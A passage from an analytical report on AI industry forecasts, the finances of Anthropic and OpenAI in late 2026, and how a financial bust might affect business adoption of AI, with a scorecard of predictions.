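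The research companies Gartner and Forrester forecast what customers would do with particular projects and budgets. In July 2024 Gartner predicted that by the end of 2025 organisations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept. In June 2025 it predicted that they would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Gartner cited rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls for both forecasts, and also poor data for the first. The concern about risk controls may include unreliability, but Gartner did not list wrong answers as a separate reason.

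In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester (2025) predicted in October that companies would defer a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027. It based this forecast on financial returns. Only 15% of decision-makers had seen AI raise their organisation's earnings, so Forrester expected finance chiefs to get more say over AI budgets. Companies could defer this much and still spend much more than before. For example, a company that spent $1 million in 2025 and planned to spend $3 million in 2026 could defer a quarter of that plan and still more than double its spending, to $2.25 million.

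### The optimists

beSpacific's *Gen AI* names three optimists in Goldman's 2024 report, Joseph Briggs, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, who expected AI eventually to earn more than it cost. Briggs estimated it would raise American productivity by about 9% over ten years, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. He assumed AI would eventually automate about a quarter of all work tasks, whereas Acemoglu counted only tasks that would be profitable to automate within the decade.

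According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in November 2025 that the company's annualised revenue would reach $20 billion that year. Annualised revenue projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, so for a growing company this figure is higher than the revenue earned over the past year. OpenAI said it reached the target, while StrictlyVC puts its actual revenue for 2025 at $13 billion.

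Some of the boldest forecasts came in the spring of 2026, when companies were encouraging employees to use as many tokens as possible. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, recalls talk in May of OpenAI going public at a valuation of $1 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion. OpenAI postponed its flotation to 2027, and Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion. According to Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, Elon Musk told investors that summer that SpaceX, which now owns an AI developer, would have $1 trillion in annual revenue before the end of the decade.

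The table scores the main forecasts as of early December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, August 2023 | The bubble "could" burst if hallucination continues | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence in two to three years | Too vague without an agreed test |
| Marcus, August 2024 | Financial collapse, probably before 2025 | Failed |
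| Covello, June 2024 | Lagging shares will force big technology companies to spend less | Failed |
| Covello, June 2024 | Returns will not justify the investment | Open |
| Cahn, June 2024 | Revenue falls far short of what the investment requires | Fulfilled so far |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity gain of about 0.7% in ten years | Open until 2034 |
| Briggs, 2024 | Productivity gain of about 9% in ten years | Open until 2034 |
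| Gartner, July 2024 | 30% of generative AI projects abandoned by the end of 2025 | Probably fulfilled |
| Gartner, June 2025 | More than 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Forrester, October 2025 | A quarter of planned 2026 spending deferred | No published measure |
| Altman, November 2025 | $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 | Fulfilled, by OpenAI's account |
| Cahn, December 2025 | No delay in adoption in 2026 | Fulfilled |
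| Investors, May 2026 | Flotations at $1 trillion (OpenAI) and $2 trillion (Anthropic) | Not met |

The score for Gartner's 2024 forecast is based on S&P Global's survey, in which companies had already dropped an average of 46% of their proofs of concept a year before the forecast's deadline.

Sceptics have been most accurate about the gap between investment and revenue, and least accurate about when a crash would come and about customers losing faith. A crash in 2027 would not vindicate a forecast made for 2024, because a forecaster who predicts a crash every year will probably be right eventually.

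### The suppliers' finances in late 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81 billion. Three days earlier, Marcus had written that the shares would not be easy to sell in a falling market. After an initial rally, the shares fell 12% in a single day, Landymore reported. But by early December they were about 46% above their $83 offer price, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026).

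The two largest developers are in very different condition:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result per dollar of revenue | Profit of $0.15 | Loss of $1.09 |
| Future commitments | Nearly $900 billion | About $750 billion for computing by the end of 2029 |

Part of the revenue gap comes from different accounting for sales through cloud companies. The figure for Anthropic's commitments comes from *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (Marcus, 2026) and may not cover the same kinds of obligation as the figure for OpenAI's.

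OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and 20% below its target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders attributed this mainly to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Its computing commitments, if spread evenly, would come to roughly $240 billion a year, nearly five times its current revenue. The company replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

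Anthropic is still growing, but more slowly. Its revenue rose by $6.84 billion in the second quarter and by $5.40 billion in the third, according to SaaStr. Smaller AI companies are mostly growing too. Tedeschi found that payments to AI companies through Stripe rose 103% in the year to 8 November, compared with 33% for other companies that sell software by subscription. The median AI company grew by 41%. These figures measure payments received, not profit, so companies with growing sales may still be losing money.

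Debt is the AI boom's weakest point. "Neoclouds" such as CoreWeave borrow money to buy AI chips and rent them out. They borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand would keep soaring (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*). Rising interest rates have made that debt more expensive. On 5 November, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). CoreWeave's shares fell 12% that day and Nvidia's fell 9%. The sell-off continued for weeks, and on 25 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index lost more than 4% (The Irish Times, 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*).

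### Does any of this trace to reliability?

Most of the financial trouble has other documented causes. The sell-off of 5 November came two days after American voters backed limits on data centres and the Democrats won the midterm elections. The bank UBS estimated, according to Reuters, that pauses in data-centre construction could put at risk around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Investors also worried about financing and returns. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) links an earlier fall, in October, to a report on OpenAI's revenue.

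Price competition explains part of Anthropic's slowdown. By one reading of its filing, price cuts cost it about $600 million in the third quarter. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion, compared with a rise of $6.84 billion the quarter before, so the cuts account for roughly 40% of the slowdown. Customers have also set tighter spending limits and begun using cheaper Chinese models for some of their work. Landymore attributes this to cost, and mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. Because so few customers account for most of Anthropic's revenue, it slows noticeably when they spend less.

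OpenAI's stall is harder to explain. Customers may have found GPT-6.2 unreliable, too expensive or no better than its competitors, and the published accounts do not distinguish between these reasons. Companies were still adopting OpenAI's products before the stall. In September, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for them rose by 1.1 percentage points, to 40.6%.

The clearest direct link to visible failures is legal liability. In October Marcus argued that badly controlled agents had made liability "a major new issue" for the developers' valuations. He may be right about investors, who care about lawsuits against OpenAI even if its customers do not. But he did not estimate the cost, and so far no one has traced either developer's slower growth to liability.

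Unreliability may matter more because it limits how much customers will pay. Marcus writes that "without reliability, profits are limited." If a model needed no checking, a company could pay the developer some of what it now spends on reviewers. LexisNexis' *Business leaders agree AI is the future* describes how Cando, a North American rail company, tested a chatbot meant to help employees study safety rules. The models misread some rules and invented others, so Cando shelved the project, though it went on testing other uses of AI. Its managers were reacting to their own test, so the developer would have lost this sale even if no AI failure had ever reached the news.

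Errors could plausibly limit what vendors can charge for models, but this cannot explain why growth slowed in the autumn of 2026 in particular, unless models had become less reliable or customers had only then noticed the errors. The popularity of cheaper models is also evidence against a price limit being the main cause.

### What a bust would do to adoption

A financial bust could raise or lower prices. Data centres without enough customers at current prices would have to offer discounts. Briefly's *AI bubble to deflate as firms delay spend, warns Forrester* reports that Forrester expected this, writing that providers would "chase fill rate". Developers that now lose money might have to charge more. OpenAI spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in, so it would have to roughly double its prices to break even if its costs and sales volume stayed the same. It could avoid much of that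 increase by spending less on new models.

A doubling of prices would hardly matter to the median business on Ramp, whose bill would rise from about $16 to $33 per employee a month. For the heaviest users, it would rise from about $10,200 to $20,400, enough to make many of them cut back. Higher prices would therefore reduce how much businesses spend on language models and how heavily they use them much more than how many businesses use them.

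The failure of an AI supplier would disrupt its customers. Most could switch to another supplier, but a company that has built its agents around one developer's tools might need months to do so. Customers of small AI companies face more risk because those companies depend on investors for cash. AI companies received 86% of the $412.7 billion in American venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to StrictlyVC, so many would close if that funding suddenly stopped. New owners could still keep using the infrastructure, as they did after the dot-com crash.

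Slower improvement would probably do the most lasting damage. It would set back delegation most, because companies would have to wait longer for models reliable enough to work without review. Current uses would survive, because a model that drafts letters well today would still do so after its developer's shares had fallen.

A severe bust could also cause a recession. Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, told CNN in November that investment booms in new technology always reach a plateau, and that the only question was whether this one would end in "a soft recession or something more dramatic". Companies short of money would cut experimental projects first, though some would use AI more to save on wages. Managers might also take the crash as proof that the technology does not work, even if debt and high valuations had caused it.
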